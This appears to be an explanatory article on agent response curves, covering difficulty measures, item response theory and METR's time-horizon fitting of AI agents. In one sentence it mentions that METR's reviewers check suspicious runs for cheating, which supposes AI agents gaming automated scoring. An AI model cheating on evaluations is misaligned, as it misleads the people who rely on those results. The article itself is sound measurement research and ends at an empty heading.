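# Agent response curves: performance plotted against task difficulty, and what equal areas conceal

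## What an agent response curve shows

An agent response curve plots how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. The horizontal axis shows difficulty, from easy to hard, and the vertical axis shows the success rate, from 0 (the agent fails every task at that level) to 1 (it solves every task). The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. In AI research it is a program, and the curve describes its performance in more detail than the single average score people usually use to compare programs.

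A task here is anything an agent can attempt and an examiner can score. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) lists sudokus, mazes, Pacman and translation from English to Spanish, along with a test in which a dolphin earned a reward for choosing the smaller of two quantities. Many tasks allow only a right or wrong result on each attempt, or trial, while others give partial credit, which the examiner scales to lie between 0 and 1. An agent may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so examiners use its expected result, the average over many trials.

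AI researchers usually collect tasks into a benchmark and report the average result. Suppose a benchmark has fifty tasks, ten at each of five levels of difficulty, and an agent solves 10, 9, 6, 2 and 0 of them as the levels rise. Its score is 27 out of 50, or 54%. Its response curve shows the fraction solved at each level, which is 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The score is the average of these five points, and they can't be recovered from it.

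Write h for a level of difficulty and ψ(h) for the height of the curve there. The definition in Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, comes to this, with the sum running over every task μ whose difficulty is h:

ψ(h) = Σ p(μ | h) · E[R(μ)]

R(μ) is the agent's result on task μ, E[R(μ)] is its expected value, and p(μ | h) is the chance that an examiner picks μ when choosing a task of difficulty h. If all tasks at a level are equally likely, ψ(h) is the agent's mean success on them. The formula also depends on a difficulty function, which assigns each task a number for how hard it is, and on a way of picking tasks within a level. Changing either can change the curve even if the agent stays the same.

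### Four shapes

The simplest shape is a step, where the agent always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails beyond it. High jumping is roughly like this. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues used that comparison, remarking that someone who can clear six feet can surely clear five feet ten. They doubted that mental tasks were so orderly, because the tasks vary so much. Yet they got something close to a step by making each task large. One of their composite tasks combined forty short questions on sentence completion, arithmetic, vocabulary and comprehension, and people passed by getting at least twenty right. Of 240 people, 103 failed one such composite, and only four of those passed the next harder one.

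On single short questions, the same people's success would decline over a much wider range of difficulty, since one gap in knowledge can decide the result. This gentle decline is the second shape, so the steepness of a curve depends partly on how much work the examiner counts as one task. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, hypothesize that a curve's left end may be below 1 because of carelessness and its right end above 0 because of guessing.

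A flat line means that difficulty, as measured, makes no difference to this agent. For example, an agent that picks at random among five options gets a flat line at 0.2. If the line is near the top or bottom of the graph, the tasks are probably all too easy or all too hard. A flat line in between is more surprising and suggests that the difficulty numbers may measure something that does not matter to the agent.

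A curve can also rise, meaning that the agent does better on harder tasks. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001), in *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*, assume that a person's curve never rises, but note that this assumption can fail if the questions measure different traits or if the difficulty numbers do not rank the questions in the same order for everyone. For example, a very able student who is still learning English can produce a rising stretch by misreading several easy questions and solving the hard ones.

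### A first real curve: the C-test

The C-test, from the late 1990s, is a convenient first example because its designers computed the difficulty of every task in advance, without reference to how anyone performed. It looks like part of an IQ test. The test-taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to supply the next one. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, prints three of the series:

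| Difficulty h | Series | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ... | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ... | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, ... | d |

The first series moves three letters at a time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one running forwards in twos (a, c, e, g). The number h comes from Levin's Kt, which is the smallest total, among all programs that generate the series, of the program's length and the logarithm of the steps it takes to run. The designers then drew the same number of series at random for each level.

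These numbers took a lot of computation. A later paper on a different AI test, which Hernández-Orallo quotes, put the amount at more than two trillion program runs for a program of 15 symbols. He answers that test designers do this computation only once, before anyone takes the test, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are worth more than thousands of useless ones.

When people took the C-test, their hit rate (the share of series they continued correctly) fell as h rose from 7 to 14, where it was very small. In preliminary results, their performance also correlated with their scores on an IQ test. The easiest and hardest levels did little to tell people apart, because a level that nearly everyone solves adds about the same amount to every total, and one that almost nobody solves adds about nothing. The differences must come from the levels where some people succeed and others fail, and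 Hernández-Orallo concludes that examiners should put most of their effort there.

The human C-test curve pools the results of many people. Even if each person's curve were a perfect step, with the steps at different difficulty levels, the average would still be a gentle slope. So the pooled curve is good evidence that computed difficulty tracks difficulty for people, but poor evidence about the shape of any one person's curve.

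### Older versions of the idea

In 1927, Thorndike and his colleagues described a person's intellect by three quantities. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, opens a chapter on response curves with the definitions of these quantities. Altitude is the difficulty at which a person reaches a given rate of success, such as one half. Width is the percentage of tasks the person gets right at one difficulty. Area is the number of tasks done correctly, or that number as a percentage of the whole list. Plotting width against difficulty gives a response curve.

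Thorndike and colleagues also noticed that one number can leave out something of interest. They imagined two people who both get 20 out of 40 questions right at the same level, and so have the same altitude. Over seven levels of increasing difficulty centred on that one, the first person gets 39, 36, 29, 20, 17, 11 and 6 right, and the second gets 30, 28, 27, 20, 18, 6 and 0. People could in principle differ far more than this, but the team found large divergences to be "very scarce". Across groups that ranged from adults with severe intellectual disabilities to university students, a person's altitude predicted the number of right answers at each level almost perfectly, once the team had corrected for measurement error. The correction was slightly too large, since the corrected correlations averaged 1.03 in five of the groups and no true correlation can exceed 1, but even the uncorrected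 correlations between altitude and total right answers were above 0.9. All the questions were verbal or arithmetical, and the team expected a weaker relation on a test that included pictures or knowledge of music and art.

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, then came upon the curve several more times. According to Trabin and Weiss, Charles Mosier proposed it in the early 1940s, along with a measure of how variable one person's answers are. That measure had a reliability of 0.55, against 0.88 for his measure of ability, and Trabin and Weiss suspect that the low figure discouraged researchers for thirty years. Weiss drew a "trace line" for each test-taker in 1973, as a by-product of computerised testing. The same plot was called a "subject characteristic curve" in 1975 and a "person characteristic curve" in 1977, and Trabin and Weiss renamed it the person response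 curve in 1979.

Trabin and Weiss introduce the curve with three invented people who each answer exactly half of a test correctly. Person A gets all the very easy questions right and none of the very hard ones. Persons B and C miss about a fifth of the very easy ones and get some of the very hard ones right. The total score doesn't show these differences. Trabin and Weiss then looked for such differences among 151 psychology students at the University of Minnesota, who answered 216 vocabulary questions, sorted into nine bands of 24 by difficulty. For over 90% of the students, a standard statistical model predicted the whole curve well from the student's ability and the known properties of the questions, and only a few students departed from it significantly. Like Thorndike's result, this suggests that on a narrow test a person's overall ability largely determines the shape of the curve. Neither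 result is much evidence about agents that differ from one another more than college students do.

Researchers also disagreed about whether two people's curves should be able to cross, so that one person is better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of the simplest statistical model of test answers, held that an abler person should have the better chance on every question. He considered a crossing a fault in the measurement and thought the tester should remove the questions that caused it from the person's record. Trabin and Weiss objected that this view ignores guessing and real differences between questions, and that it rules out a finer diagnosis of the test-taker. The dispute is over whether a test should produce one fair ranking, which gives reason to remove crossings, or show what a particular agent will do, which gives reason to keep them.

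The term "agent response curve" comes from universal psychometrics, the name Hernández-Orallo and others use for their programme of extending mental testing to animals and machines. His 2014 note credits the term to an earlier paper from that programme. By 2017 he was calling the same curves "agent characteristic curves".

### Curves that are easy to mistake for it

An item characteristic curve plots many test-takers' chances of success on one task against their ability. It normally rises, because abler people are more likely to get the question right. A response curve instead shows how one test-taker does on many tasks, and Trabin and Weiss show how to derive it from item curves. They take nine questions, each with its own item curve, and a person whose ability is one standard deviation above the average. Reading each item curve at that ability gives the person's chance of answering that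 question correctly: about 1.0, 1.0 and 0.98 on the three easy questions, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85 on the three of medium difficulty, and 0.08, 0.10 and 0.22 on the three hard ones. Plotting those nine chances against the difficulty of the questions gives the person's expected response curve.

The chances of a correct answer rise slightly within the middle and hard groups, even though the questions are in order of difficulty. This happens because some of the item curves cross, so the order of difficulty differs between weak and strong test-takers. Sijtsma and Meijer prove that a person's curve cannot rise if the item curves never cross and difficulty is measured as the share of people who get a question wrong.

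A learning curve plots performance against practice, and Thorndike is better known for this side of his work. A memoir of him from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes kittens that had to work a bolt. Over a series of trials, their useless movements faded out and they made the right one more and more quickly. The kittens changed while the puzzle stayed the same, whereas a response curve should test an unchanged agent on increasingly hard puzzles. This is not always easy to arrange because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, an examiner cannot reset a person or an animal between trials, so they may learn during the test.

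Unlike a response curve, a plot of score against time budget has minutes or computing steps on the horizontal axis, and shows how much better an agent does when it has longer to work. Thorndike and colleagues kept speed out of their measure of difficulty by allowing so much time that more would not have increased the number of people who succeeded. They had reason to separate the two, because among 63 university students, the correlation between speed on easy tasks and the difficulty a student could reach was only about 0.4. If an agent needs more time than it gets, its response curve holds only for the time limit used in the test.

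### Two curves with the same area

In a figure in the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo plots two response curves that he invented for illustration. One agent does better on the easier tasks and the other on the harder ones, but the areas under the curves are equal, so a total that weights every level of difficulty equally gives both agents the same score. He writes in the caption that whether failing easy tasks or excelling at difficult ones is more relevant depends on "what we may be interested in when evaluating the systems". The example leaves open whether real AI systems differ in this way and, where they do, which kind of system an evaluator should prefer for a given purpose.

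## How the difficulty of a task is measured

Whether two response curves cross depends partly on where the examiner places each task on the horizontal axis. The same results can produce a steady decline, a flat line or a zigzag, depending on the order of the tasks. Researchers measure difficulty in three main ways: they work out the length of the shortest program that can do the task, time people doing it, or look at which other agents fail.

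### From the solution

In the C-test, the program that generates a letter series also solves it, so one number describes both the task and its solution. In most tasks the two come apart. A maze can be huge and intricate, yet the simple rule of keeping one hand on the right-hand wall may still lead out of it. Hernández-Orallo therefore measures the program that solves the task and ignores how complicated the task itself is. His 2014 definition of the difficulty of a task μ is:

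h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

Here π is any program that could attempt the task, L(π) is its length in bits, and E[R(π, μ)] is, as before, its average result. The tolerance ε is how far a program's average may fall short of perfect and still be acceptable. With ε = 0.1, an average of 0.9 is enough. The difficulty of the task is the length of the shortest acceptable program. Without a tolerance, a small flaw would disqualify even a very good program, and the difficulty would be the length of the shortest perfect program.

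The task of choosing the smaller quantity, on which researchers tested the dolphin, has no single difficulty until someone sets the tolerance, ε. Hernández-Orallo considers a version with two panels, each holding up to 16 dots of various sizes, and a program that checks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on black. With 100 points per panel it is right 87% of the time, with 50 points 85%, with 10 points 75%, and with a single point 58%. Many studies treat 80% as success, and by that standard 50 points are enough and 10 are not. Reaching 99% would probably require a longer program that recognises and counts the dots, because a few large dots can make a panel darker than many small ones do.

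This definition also limits the difficulty of the tasks an agent can perform acceptably. If an agent that is itself an 80-bit program performed acceptably on a task of difficulty 90, the task would have an acceptable program of 80 bits, so its difficulty could be at most 80. In general, an agent of length L cannot perform acceptably on any task harder than L. If the examiner counts only acceptable performances as successes, the agent's response curve is zero beyond L, and the area under it is finite because each level up to L adds at most 1. Without this limit, an agent that kept even a small, constant success rate at ever higher levels would have an infinite area, and two such agents could not be ranked by area.

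For a modern AI system, the ceiling is too high to be very useful. A 100-gigabyte language model has a length of 800 billion bits, while Hernández-Orallo thinks a scale that stops at 200 bits would be more than enough for testing feasible agents. The proof doesn't show at which of those 200 levels such a model will start to fail.

Measuring difficulty by length alone also ignores how long a program takes to run. A dot-sampling program that tries a billion points is hardly longer than one that tries a hundred, so the two count as almost equally simple. Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to use the C-test's measure, Levin's Kt, which is L + log S, where S is the number of steps and the logarithm is binary. This is the logarithm of the total work needed to find the program by blind search, which would mean trying roughly 2^L candidates and running each for about S steps. But this measure removes the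 ceiling, because a very short program that runs for an enormous time can succeed at tasks of any difficulty. To restore the ceiling, the examiner has to limit the running time.

The main defect of this approach is that the number is hard to find. Any program that does the task gives an upper limit on its difficulty, but proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Some candidates never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them, so the pure length measure is uncomputable. Counting steps makes the measure computable, because the search can abandon any program that has already run too long to beat the best one so far. But the search already took a lot of computation for the C-test's short letter series, and nobody could search this way for the shortest program that repairs a bug in a large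 piece of software.

When applied to single questions, the definition above makes 6/3 and 1252/626 equally easy, because a program that just prints "2" solves both. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines a question's difficulty only as part of a wider task, such as division in general. He finds the best program for the whole task at each tolerance, from very lax to very strict. The question's difficulty is the resources required by the least demanding of these programs that also solves it. In a test of letter series, for example, a crude program that knows only the simplest patterns will continue aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, so aaaaaaa gets the lower difficulty. This matters for AI benchmarks because most consist of single questions.

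### From human effort

Another way to measure a task's difficulty is to time skilled people doing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this method at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 170 tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing stock-trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The people timed were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They knew the field but had not seen the task before.

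The difficulty of each task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Kwa and colleagues then take the logarithm of the time, so that going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from four hours to eight. The scale does not depend on the results of any AI system, and everybody understands its unit. Building it took over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, and the team still had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

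The main defect of measuring difficulty by human completion time is that the time depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. A task that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore take a contractor anywhere from 50 minutes to three hours. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would, perhaps because the agents, like the contractors, were new to the code.

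Time also mixes difficulty with the amount of work. Copying out a thousand addresses takes hours but no insight, while a person may see the trick to a puzzle within a minute or never see it. A scale that uses only successful attempts leaves out the people who never see it.

### From other agents' failures

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to give the tasks to many agents and record the share that fail each one. If 70% of the agents fail a task, its difficulty could be set at 0.7. But this measure is misleading when different agents attempt different tasks, because a task that only strong agents have tried will look easier than it is.

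Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of every task and the ability of every agent together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, an agent of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty b has a 50% chance of solving it. If ability is higher than difficulty by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is lower by 2, the chance is 12%. At the start, the examiner knows only which agents solved which tasks, and has to estimate both θ and b from that. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) describes a common way to do this. The examiner starts with a guess at the abilities, such as each agent's number of right answers, and finds the difficulties that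 best fit the results. The examiner then treats those difficulties as known, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Richer versions add a floor for lucky guesses and a number a, called discrimination, which multiplies θ − b and measures how sharply a task separates strong agents from weak ones. Discrimination helps distinguish tasks that a simple count of failures would treat alike. If only a tenth of the agents solve a task and they are the best tenth, the task is probably just hard. If they are a random mixture of good and bad agents, the failures may have another cause, such as an error in the answer key.

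Correcting raw success rates with item response theory seems worthwhile. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had results for only about half of all model-task pairs. It predicted human working times from two measures of difficulty, one based on raw success rates and the other on item response theory, and checked the predictions on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human times. The predictions from raw success rates were much too short, while 92% of those from item response theory were between half and double the recorded time.

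Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for these are unreliable. If every agent fails a task, the results show that it is harder than the others but not by how much. This makes the right-hand end of the curve, where the hardest tasks are, difficult to measure.

Difficulty and ability are also estimated from each other, and nothing outside the table of results fixes either of them. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no prediction, and it becomes true almost by definition that agents fail at difficult tasks. Still, the estimates are informative if they predict results that did not go into them, and to some extent they do. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of the questions in six datasets, using the results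 of more than 4,000 language models for each. They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, whose results had not been used in the estimates, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

The Rasch formula also gives an agent with a higher θ a better chance on every task, so the fitted curves of two agents can't cross, whatever their actual results. Adding discrimination doesn't change this as long as a is positive. To check whether two agents' curves cross, a researcher can take the difficulties from item response theory but has to plot the agents' actual results against them.

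A task's measured difficulty also depends on the population attempting it. Long multiplication is easy for pocket calculators and hard for ten-year-olds. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes difficulty as human-centred when it is estimated from humans and AI-centred when it is estimated from AI systems. According to the paper, systems that fail easy tasks and solve hard ones can make the difficulties very unstable if the examiner simply averages failures, whereas item response theory gives such systems less influence. This steadies the scale, but the scale then mostly reflects what is hard for conventional agents, and the agents with less influence are the most likely to have curves that cross the others.

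A task that no agent has attempted has no difficulty value on this scale. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore trained programs to predict difficulty from the features of a task. The programs worked well for recognising letters, where the predicted and actual difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation), but they worked poorly for judging whether a film review is positive.

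Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the idea to coding agents, which are expensive to test. One run through the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. The researchers fit the Rasch model to existing results, then hold the resulting difficulties fixed and fit a linear formula that predicts them from a description of each task. The description draws on the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests that check the answer and the surrounding code. It also includes ratings by a language model, for instance of how much specialist knowledge the task needs.

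Ge and colleagues score the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The last two rows of the table are for benchmarks whose results the method was not given.

| Tasks to predict | Agent's or model's average success only | Difficulty predicted from features (best version) | Difficulty from actual results |
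| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Whole new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole new benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions close a little over half the gap between knowing nothing about the tasks and having their real results. On a new benchmark they close less than two-fifths of it, and Ge and colleagues recommend treating them as a coarse first estimate. Predictions from the problem statement alone were usually worse, which suggests that someone who reads only the question will often misjudge how hard a coding task is. The predictions also have the population problem, since the formula is fitted to existing agents' failures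 and a new kind of agent could find different tasks hard.

### Difficult for whom?

Each of the three scales measures difficulty for different agents. Program length measures it for a searcher who starts from nothing. By that measure, translating English into Spanish is very hard, because even the shortest program that does it must contain thousands of words and their meanings, yet a bilingual person does it without effort. Human time measures difficulty for people with a certain training, and item response theory measures it for whichever agents are in the table.

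These scales would be interchangeable if everyone found the same tasks hard. The best evidence that this is roughly true of people and AI systems comes from METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. Liu and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' results alone and found that it accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.3.

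METR's longest task takes a person about 100,000 times as long as its shortest. Over so wide a range, almost any two sensible measures of difficulty will agree, just as height and shoe size agree more closely in a group that includes toddlers as well as adults. On Cybench, where the range is narrower, the figure for agreement fell to 45%. Kwa and colleagues also note that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models.

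Other comparisons also show people and models agreeing on large differences in difficulty and disagreeing on small ones. *HUME* (2025) compares people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and finds a rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with AI models that handle both images and text. Both tended to find the same kinds of task hard, but they agreed only weakly on which questions within each kind were hard. People were relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. They also found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally than solid ones, while the models found solid shapes easier.

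Kordi and colleagues found even less agreement when they compared their model-based difficulties with human-centred measures such as school grade, number of reasoning steps, answer length and, for one dataset, experts' ratings. Most correlations were close to zero or weakly positive, and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, but in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. This evidence is weaker than it looks because no people took these tests. School grade, for example, reflects when a subject is usually taught, and a question from a later grade can be easy for anyone who has taken the course.

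*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) has a similar limitation. It covers AI systems that mark pupils' short answers, and disagreement among human markers did not reliably predict which questions the AI systems got wrong. But markers may disagree because the marking guide is vague rather than because they find the question hard.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles that three people had also attempted. Most models did better on puzzles that more of the people had solved. The accuracy of Aya Expanse 32B rose from 18% on puzzles that all three people missed to 47% on those that all three solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people had solved. The researchers checked these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause. A human difficulty scale may therefore be a better guide to a weak model than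 to a strong one, at least for the hardest tasks, although 43 puzzles with three answers each is a small sample.

The choice of scale can change the shape of a curve. An agent that solves only the 50 easiest of 100 tasks, ranked by their difficulty for that agent, has a curve that is a perfect step. If the tasks are ranked by human time instead, and that ranking is unrelated to the agent's, the agent will solve about half the tasks at every level and its curve will be flat at about 0.5. If the two rankings partly agree, the curve will slope down with dips and bumps. For example, a model that is weak at addition and strong at fractions would show a dip where people find the questions easy and a bump where they find them hard. These irregularities would shrink on a scale based on AI results. Such a scale is therefore better for studying how an AI system's performance declines, while human time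 is more useful for predicting which human work the system can take over, even if the curve is jagged.

In 2026 a researcher used METR's data to try to predict which tasks will produce the bumps. For each task, the researcher calculated how far the success of four recent models (two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI) departed from what their fitted curves predicted from the time the task takes humans. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score, whether known methods are enough, and whether the task resembles what models are trained on. Many people in the field expect properties like these to explain where AI agents are unusually strong.

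The three properties that the researcher had named beforehand as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the others, only the sufficiency of known methods had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. The researcher still believes that AI agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the method was too crude. All the tasks were automatically scored and mostly about software, so they may not have differed enough. Most of the grades were yes or no, and errors in the human times would obscure any pattern. After reading transcripts, the researcher's best guess is that models do unusually well on tasks that resemble their training or that they can solve by many small improvements. For now, a dip in a curve plotted against human time could be a real weakness at that level of difficulty,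 or the tasks there could just be harder for machines than for people.

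## Drawing the curve from test results

Once every task has a difficulty number, an agent's results can be plotted as one point per task. The points rarely look like a curve. In METR's tests of AI agents, most points lie at 0 or 1, because an agent usually solves a task on every attempt or on none, and the zeros and ones overlap over a wide range of difficulty. To get a curve, an examiner can average the points in groups of similar difficulty or, as METR does, assume a shape and find the version of it that fits best. Other people have reanalysed METR's public data, so it is fairly clear how much the resulting numbers depend on the method.

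### Averaging within bins

In the simpler method, the examiner divides the difficulty axis into bins, averages the agent's success rates on the tasks in each bin, and plots each average at the middle of its bin. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did roughly this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Each bin covers a fourfold range of human working time. The centres are at 1, 4, 16 minutes and so on, so the 4-minute bin runs from 2 to 8 minutes. They pooled all the attempts in a bin instead of averaging success rates by task, which gives tasks with more attempts more influence.

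The width of the bins affects the shape of the plotted curve. An agent that solves every task of up to four minutes and none beyond has a perfect step curve. But if the tasks in the 2-to-8-minute bin are evenly spread around four minutes, the agent solves half of them, and the plot shows a slope passing through 0.5. Narrower bins would show the step more clearly but would hold fewer tasks, and with five tasks in a bin, one unusual task can move the plotted point by 0.2. A rolling average avoids fixed edges by averaging success, at every task length, over all tasks between half and twice that length.

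Binning doesn't assume the curve has any particular shape, so it can show a flat stretch or a rise and is a good check on a fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian compared their binned points with curves of the kind METR fits and found that the two didn't match for six models of middling ability. These models did about as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, while the fitted curves fell steadily over that range.

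Each point also needs an error bar. If p is the success rate in a bin and N is the number of attempts, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N). With ten tasks, eight attempts at each and a success rate of 0.5, N is 80 and the margin is 0.11. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the repeats add no information, so the effective N is 10 and the margin is 0.31.

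### What an average of one half can mean

An AI agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian grouped attempts by model and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. The expected share would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the fitted curves gave the right probabilities.

A curve with a height of 0.5 at some difficulty could describe an agent that always solves half of the tasks there and never solves the others, or one that solves each task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

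The difference matters to anyone who can check an agent's work and let it try again. If an agent had an even chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 87.5% of them at least once in three attempts. With a breakdown like GPT-5's, and an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would solve only 62.5%. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the other half, it would still solve 50%.

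Some of this pattern comes from plotting success against human time, since tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If the scale measured difficulty for the model instead, tasks the model always solves would less often share a level with tasks it never solves.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

METR uses the fitted curve to find an agent's time horizon. This is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success at a stated rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would.

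The roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. METR runs the agent on every task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to new testing software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks. A curve therefore describes a model and its scaffold together.

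In a note of March 2026 on its statistical method, METR gives the curve's formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = (h / t)^β

When a task is h long, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. If β is 1, a task half that long has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and a task twice that long has odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. A smaller β brings both figures closer to 50%.

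The formula resembles the Rasch model, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. But METR takes the difficulties from human times instead of estimating them, and gives each agent its own slope. Two fitted curves with different slopes always cross, possibly at a task length not found in the suite.

To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. For every task, it compares the observed success rate S with the curve's prediction p, and chooses the pair of values that gives the largest total of

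Σ w · [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without this correction, an agent that is unusually good at one kind of task could gain a lot from a large family. In practice the weights change the horizons by less than 10%.

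The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β must equal 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With a β of 1, it would have been a quarter, or three hours.

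METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much these numbers depend on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally.

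### How a better record can get a lower number

METR also tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, although the model had sometimes failed these, and left its other results unchanged. The edit only improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts almost certain success. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, the method penalises one failure as much as ten failures on tasks with even odds. A few slips on trivial tasks therefore lower the fitted curve's predictions for those tasks. The formula has only one slope, so the curve has to become flatter everywhere. Since it still has to match the model's good results on medium tasks, it ends up too high on long ones. The suite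 has few long tasks to correct this, and none over 30 hours.

Removing the slips reverses this. The horizons that METR reports imply slopes of about 0.6 before the edit and about 1 after it, which give the following predictions:

| Task length | Actual record (h = 12 hours, β ≈ 0.6) | Edited record (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
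| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 36% |

The two curves cross at about six hours. At 16 hours the edit lowers the prediction by ten percentage points, though it changed no results on tasks over 15 minutes. Both curves describe the same agent, so a crossing between two fitted curves at long task lengths is weak evidence about how agents perform on those tasks. METR saw a substantial fall in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because this model was the closest to the end of the suite.

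A mistake in METR's fitting program had a similar effect until March 2026. The program included regularization, a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model has a success rate above 50% on most of the suite, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, making the horizon too long. The horizon tends to be too short for a weak model, whose success rate is below 50% on most of the suite. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

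### Other curves for the same results

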